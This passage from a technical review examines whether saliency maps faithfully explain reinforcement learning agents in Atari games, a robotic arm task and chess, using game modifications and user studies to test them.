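For their main results, Beylier and colleagues use relevance propagation in two stages. They find the neurons in the last hidden layer that together carry at least 90 per cent of the output's relevance, then trace each of those neurons back to the pixels. They compute the profile repeatedly during training on the same 50 inputs. Because the inputs are fixed, any change in the profile must come from the network's weights, whereas an edge detector would give the same profile every time. They also repeat the main results with three other methods and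 test the agents' behaviour.

### Which agents depend on the bricks

In Breakout, they compared ten agents for each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single number. Early in training, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved, saliency shifted in all of them from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle. The bricks' share of saliency later rose to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, at around 400 points, so comparing scores alone would not have shown this difference.

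This led to a prediction that could fail: changing the look of the bricks should hurt the first two kinds of agent much more. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured

Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1, meaning the agents earned almost no reward. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. As a control, the score display and the wall above the bricks were recoloured instead, a similar number of pixels in total, and no agent did noticeably worse. The drop in reward therefore came from recolouring the bricks, not from unfamiliar colours in general.

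They then looked for a cause in the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse many times and that A2C and PPO don't use. With buffers of 100 or 1,000 entries instead of 100,000 or a million, the bricks' share fell from about 60 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the DQN agents coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, and they tested only three agents for each buffer size.

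This is the best example so far of maps revealing a weakness that the score does not show. The 60 per cent figure means little on its own, because large objects tend to receive more saliency. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, the ball's share of saliency was much higher even before the agent had learned anything. The comparison between algorithms is more reliable, because the bricks and frames were the same for all the agents. The result also held for all four saliency methods, although SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did.

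### Two balls in Pong

Beylier and colleagues next built a Pong game with a second ball. In one version, only the first ball gave a reward. In the other, the agent also gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. Fifty A2C agents learned each version. The agents from the first version had more saliency on the first ball, and those from the other version had more on the second.

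In the behavioural test, 20 agents per version played 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. They mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency. Agents from the first version also had some saliency on the worthless second ball, and they sometimes went for it, as the saliency profile had suggested.

Two details weaken the experiment. The versions differed in more than reward, because the extra ball passed through the opponent's paddle in the second version. The control for colour was also weak. The researchers swapped the balls' colours and trained new agents, which showed the same preferences. But the network received greyscale frames, and by the usual conversion formula the two colours have brightnesses of 236 and 226 out of 255, so the swap changed the agents' input very little.

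### Buttons that move

The third test used a simulated arm with 26 muscles, which had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agent received camera images and proprioception (the positions and movements of the arm's joints). Proprioception got the larger share of saliency. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned where the buttons were and no longer needed to see them.

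Ten new agents were trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random. The buttons' share of saliency was higher in these agents than in ten trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009). With the gradient method, the difference was in the same direction but not conclusive.

However, the new agents hardly learned the task. They scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the comparison is between competent agents and mostly failing ones. The comparison also doesn't test the original agents. A more direct experiment would move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and check whether it reaches for the old positions.

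### What the object profiles leave out

Someone must decide what counts as an object before the calculation starts. In Atari games, the labels can come from the game's memory, but with camera images, a program must first separate the objects. Anything without a label gets no share, and neither does a relation such as the distance between two objects. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also used only frames where all the objects were visible and none overlapped, which may leave out some of the most interesting moments, such as collisions.

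The shares of saliency also depend on what the labels leave out. In the custom Pong games, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method put more than 60 per cent of their saliency on the background, so a profile that covers only the objects describes less than 40 per cent of the total.

The profile isn't specific to an action either. A2C and PPO agents get both the policy and the state value from the same last hidden layer, and the gradient and blur versions of the profile are computed for that layer as a whole. So a large share may reflect how well the game is going instead of what the agent will do next, as with the invented agent's score counter.

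### The Pong agents that watched their opponent

Importance maps made in ordinary Pong did not reveal a shortcut the agents used. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made maps of PPO and DQN agents that played well. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as most people would expect of an agent that returns the ball and tries to get it past the opponent.

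They found the real strategy with a different kind of agent, which computes relations such as the distance between two objects and chooses its actions with a readable decision tree. The tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the two stay at almost the same height. Their heights had a correlation of 99.6 per cent over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore hit the ball by matching the opponent's height.

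To see whether the neural network agents did this too, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in a single position, where a PPO agent makes the right move when the opponent is visible but moves down, away from the ball, when the opponent is hidden.

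The agents might have failed only because an invisible opponent is unfamiliar, but two further results make this less likely. Agents also did worse when the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after returning the ball. And the decision tree agent, when trained without information about the opponent, learned to play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent, so the ball is enough to play well.

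Delfosse and colleagues took these results as a reason to doubt the faithfulness of the maps. But the maps marked the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it; people were wrong about why. They could have made the same mistake with a map that passed every test of faithfulness, because such a map can't show whether the agent uses the paddle to aim past it or to find the ball.

An agent could use the same shortcut in the two-ball Pong of Beylier and colleagues, because the opponent always matches the height of the first ball. Their test shows which ball an agent goes for, but not whether it finds that ball by looking at it. Hiding the opponent would help test this.

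### Making the game easier

If an agent fails in a changed game, the new game may just be harder. For this reason, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues mostly made games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in their version the cars stand still. They also had more than 120 people play 15 games, each in its original form and in one changed version. People did better in 13 of the changed games and worse in two. But IMPALA, which adapted best of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

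The researchers picked these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary change would lower an agent's score. A drop in score also doesn't identify the shortcut. An agent that fails to cross a road full of parked cars may have learned to time its steps by the traffic, or its network may react oddly to frames in which nothing moves. Blüml and colleagues write that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. In Pong, however, the researchers first had a readable decision tree, which showed them what to alter. A saliency map can also suggest what to alter, as it did with the Breakout bricks.

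Tools for making such changes have improved. *HackAtari* (2024) began with 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. It changes a game by overwriting its memory. To stop the Pong opponent, for example, the program checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. It can't change anything the memory doesn't store, such as the ladders in the platform game Kangaroo.

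Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (*JAXtari*, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly or move and hide objects after each step. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, and most did worse in the modified versions. Training on 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so repeating a test on several agents is practical. But the rewritten games differ slightly from the originals, and agents don't transfer reliably between them. *HackAtari* is therefore the better choice for explaining an existing Atari agent, while *JAXtari* suits researchers who can train a new one.

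### Testing a claim step by step

The Breakout tunnel makes a good example, since the case study didn't measure where the ball went.

1. Write down the claim in full: the tunnel is salient because the agent has learned to recognise a gap in the wall, and it therefore hits the ball towards the gap.
2. Before making any change, write down what it should do, and what a rival explanation predicts. If the agent aims at gaps, its shots will follow the gap to a new place. If it has memorised a route, they will go on landing in the old place.
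3. Change the game. Save a moment with a nearly finished tunnel and make copies with the gap elsewhere in the wall. Leave the ball and paddle as they were, and wait until the agent's whole stack of frames comes from the changed game.
4. Let the agent play on, and record where the ball next hits the wall and how much saliency falls on the gap. Repeat this from many starting positions and, if possible, with several agents trained separately.
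5. Run the controls. With no gap in the wall, how often does the ball reach the same places anyway? Does recolouring a similar number of pixels elsewhere, such as in the score display, change the agent's play? Can a person, or an agent trained on the changed game, still play it well?

The two measurements can disagree:

| Saliency follows the gap | Shots follow the gap | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
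| Yes | Yes | The claim holds for the positions tested |
| Yes | No | The network responds to the gap, but the agent doesn't aim at it |
| No | Yes | The agent aims at the gap and the map misses it, perhaps because of redundant cues |
| No | No | The claim is wrong, or true only of the gap's usual position |

If the shots stop following the gap and the agent also plays badly in the controls, the test is inconclusive. A smaller change, such as moving the gap by the width of one brick, may then produce a clearer result.

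## Finding out whether a map helps people judge an agent

People usually look at a saliency map to help them decide something, such as whether an agent will cope outside the game it was trained on. Researchers need a separate test of whether the map improves that decision, because even a faithful map can be useless for it. For example, an agent that follows the ball and one that goes left for any ball have the same correct map, so nobody could use it to pick the better agent. An incorrect map can also be convincing, as an edge detector's outline of the ball and the paddle is.

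Researchers have measured people's responses in several ways:

| Measure | What participants do | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Say whether the map helped | People like the map |
| Trust | Say how far they would rely on the agent | People are confident in the agent, whether or not it deserves it |
| Agreement with human reasons | Mark what they think matters, or judge whether the map is reasonable | The map matches what people expect |
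| Prediction | Say what the agent will do next | People can anticipate the agent in situations like those tested |
| Choice of agent | Pick the better of two agents | People can tell a good agent from a bad one |

Only prediction and choice have correct answers that depend on the agent. Trust becomes informative when researchers vary the quality of the agents, because people should then trust the good agents more than the bad ones.

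### Asking people whether the map helped

Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine frames from Super Mario Bros, Enduro and Seaquest, each with the agent's action and VisionMask's map. They report that over 89 per cent found the maps helpful. But according to their appendix, participants answered yes or no to whether the map was reasonable and matched their own understanding, which measures agreement more than helpfulness. There was no comparison group that saw other maps or no maps, so we can't tell how many people would have said yes to a map from RISE, or to one made for a different agent.

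Zuo and colleagues also write that the maps help users "calibrate appropriate trust". Their study didn't test this, since nobody had to distinguish an agent that deserved trust from one that didn't.

An explanation can also help people without satisfying them much. In the three user studies in his 2024 thesis, Huber found that summaries of an agent's strategy improved people's understanding and made their trust more appropriate, but people were not very satisfied with the explanations.

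### Agreement with human reasons and human gaze

Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and kept the pieces that a majority marked. SARFA's maps matched these marks better than those of two earlier perturbation methods, scoring a marked piece higher than an unmarked one 92 per cent of the time. They also compared ways of combining SARFA's two components, and chose the harmonic mean because it matched the experts' marks best.

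The experts marked what makes the move good, which may not be what led Stockfish to play it. Stockfish searches through future positions and scores them, and its choice may depend on a piece that no person would mention. The two are more likely to match in puzzles with a single correct move, because a program that reliably finds the move must respond to the pieces that make it work. In most games, an agent can play well using information that people wouldn't guess.

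Suppose someone plants a hint in the background of the invented agent's frame, and a second agent learns to use the hint instead of the ball. The hint adds 2, 1 and 0 to the second agent's Q-values, and the ball adds nothing. People who watch either agent play would say it goes left because of the ball.

| Map marks | Agreement with people | Original agent still goes left | Hint-reading agent still goes left |
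|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ball | Full | Yes | No |
| Only the background | None | No | Yes |

Anyone who chose maps by how well they agree with people would pick the wrong map for the second agent, the agent users most need to be warned about.

Human gaze has the same weakness. A network receives the whole frame, whereas people see sharply only where they are looking. A player may look at an enemy that doesn't affect the next move, or react to something at the edge of their vision. A human Pong player would probably watch the ball. Comparison with gaze would therefore count against the map in which Greydanus and colleagues saw little besides the agent's own paddle, whether or not it was faithful.

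Once a map has passed tests of faithfulness, a mismatch between it and a person's explanation is still useful, because it suggests where the agent plays differently from a person. Researchers can check this by changing the game. In one of Zuo and colleagues' examples, a person explained that Mario moves left to avoid a Piranha Plant, and the map marked the plant. That agreement is weak evidence that the plant mattered to the agent. Zuo and colleagues also removed the plant from the frame, and the agent jumped right instead, which is much stronger evidence.

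### Predicting the next action

Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps on 40 people, split into two groups of 20. Everyone watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before an important turn. One group then saw screenshots of the last three frames, and the other saw the maps of those frames instead. Both groups predicted which way Pac-Man would go. The map group was right 58.0 per cent of the time and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent. Given how much individuals varied, the true effect of the maps could be from about 6 points worse to 9 points better.

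The tie is hard to interpret because the maps replaced the screenshots. The map group couldn't clearly see the walls or identify the objects, so doing equally well might count as a success. But the maps explained the Q-value of the action the agent was about to take, so they may have revealed part of the answer.

Results also varied a lot between clips. In one, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the pellets. A map ought to help in a case like this, because the agent doesn't do what a person would. But this was one of only ten clips, and none of the differences between the groups on single clips remains significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons.

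In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 participants who had never studied AI watched an agent choose which of four objects to attack in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice before seeing what it did and an explanation. The explanation therefore couldn't give away the choice they were predicting and could help only with later ones.

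One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Reward bars come from an agent that learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward c, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Each bar showed one of these parts for one action. The maps showed how much each part changed when Anderson and colleagues altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages people to read them like a human's gaze.

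No explanation improved predictions consistently. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, the people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. The group that saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Such descriptions are hard to judge, so Anderson and colleagues scored them mainly on whether they included four basic facts about the agent. People who saw both maps and reward bars scored higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, scored higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012), but the evidence that maps raised scores was weaker (p = 0.086).

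People may also learn different things from the two explanations. Eight participants noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming friends even when it attacked enemies, and all eight had seen reward bars. Fifteen noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen maps. If half the participants saw each kind of explanation, all eight in the first group would have seen reward bars by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time, and ten or more of the fifteen in the second would have seen maps by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

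One way to avoid overwhelming people is to choose what to highlight based on what they would conclude from it. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), an agent travels through tunnels of coloured cells and uses a model of its observer to choose which cells to highlight. It highlights rewards and obstacles but leaves out other colours, because marking those would lead the modelled observer to infer the wrong policy. The preliminary results are example maps, and real observers may draw different conclusions than the modelled observer does.

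### Maps as hints for chess players

Puri and colleagues gave 40 club-level chess players 15 puzzles, some without a map and some with a map of Stockfish's move.

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (per cent) | 56.7 | 72.4 | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.5 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 102.3 |

Players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with no map, but fewer with either of the other two kinds. According to the paper's text, the maps of Iyer and colleagues were marginally better than no map, but its table shows they were worse. If the answers were split evenly among the four conditions, each percentage is based on about 150 answers, and SARFA's 16-point lead over no map is unlikely to be due to chance.

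This is the clearest evidence that a bad map can be worse than no map. But it doesn't show that SARFA helps people understand Stockfish, because a map that explains the correct move also works as a hint. A map that marked only the piece to move and its destination would probably help players even more, but it wouldn't explain why Stockfish chose the move.

### Choosing the better agent

Greydanus and colleagues added a hint to the top of each frame, a few pixels whose brightness showed which action an expert agent would most probably take. They trained one agent to imitate the expert with these hints, and a control agent with random values in the same place. Both agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

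They then showed 31 students videos of both agents playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 chose the control agent, 15 chose the agent that used the hints and 5 couldn't tell. With maps, 18 chose the control agent, 8 chose the agent that used the hints and 5 couldn't tell. After seeing the maps, two thirds of the students also correctly named the hint pixels as the main source of information for the agent that used them. Most had previously named the ball.

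The question is a good one because it has a right answer that people couldn't find by watching. But the same students saw the same videos twice, so some may have improved just by watching again. The sample was also small. If all 26 students who chose an agent the second time had been guessing, they would have split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8 about 8 per cent of the time.

The 2017 workshop version of the paper treats the survey as evidence both that the maps help non-experts and that they reflect the agents' attention. The survey supports only the claim about non-experts. The planted hint provides evidence for the claim about attention, because the researchers knew which pixels one agent had been trained to use and the maps marked them.

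A planted hint is also unusually easy to recognise as a fault, because a strip of dots obviously shouldn't matter. But the maps for the Pong agents that found the ball by watching their opponent looked reasonable, since they marked the ball and both paddles. A study that uses only planted hints will therefore overestimate how often maps help people find real faults.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, drew LRP-argmax maps over strategy summaries, which are short selections of moments from an agent's play. They measured the effects of the maps and the summaries, separately and together. Participants had to describe what the agents had learned, identify the better agent and rate their satisfaction. The choice of moments in the summary strongly affected how well people understood the agents.

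The maps were less successful. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites the study as showing that maps did not explain single decisions well, and replaces them with reward bars. In his thesis, Huber concludes that explanations built into the agent did better than those computed afterwards. However, the maps were shown in videos, while the reward bars came with still images that people could explore at their own pace. Huber found that interactive presentation worked better than video, so the format may explain part of the difference.

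### A study with a deliberately wrong map

A study should include people who see the map, people who see no map, and people who see a wrong map that looks just as good. The last group is needed because any overlay may make people look more carefully.

Iyer and colleagues came close to this in a second task. After each clip, participants judged whether three map frames belonged to it. In half the trials, the maps came from another clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, so they often failed to notice a wrong map. Iyer and colleagues didn't test whether the wrong maps led people to misjudge the agent.

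A sound study could go as follows:

1. Train several pairs of agents that score about equally well in the normal game, where one agent in each pair relies on a shortcut. Confirm the shortcut by changing the game. Include some shortcuts that use objects people expect to matter, such as the opponent's paddle.
2. Assign each participant at random to see the videos alone, with the correct maps or with wrong ones. Choose the clips by a fixed rule and give every group the same time.
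3. Make the wrong maps by swapping the agents within each pair. Run the partner's network on the same frames and show its map. The map then fits the picture and has the usual sharpness, but it explains the wrong agent.
4. Ask which agent will score higher in a particular changed version of the game, then run that version to get the answer. Also ask what each agent will do on new frames, shown without maps so that they can't give the action away.
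5. Ask how sure people are and whether the maps helped.

If each person judges one pair, the study needs about 150 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 75 per cent correct. Having each person judge several pairs would reduce this number, but the analysis must then account for correlation between answers from the same person.

If correct maps help and swapped maps mislead, people are using the information in the maps. If both help equally, the benefit comes from something else, such as closer attention to the screen. If swapped maps mislead but correct ones don't help, people believe the maps without learning anything from them, and it would be safer to show none. The share of people who call a swapped map helpful, which the last question measures, is the baseline that a figure like Zuo and colleagues' 89 per cent has to exceed.
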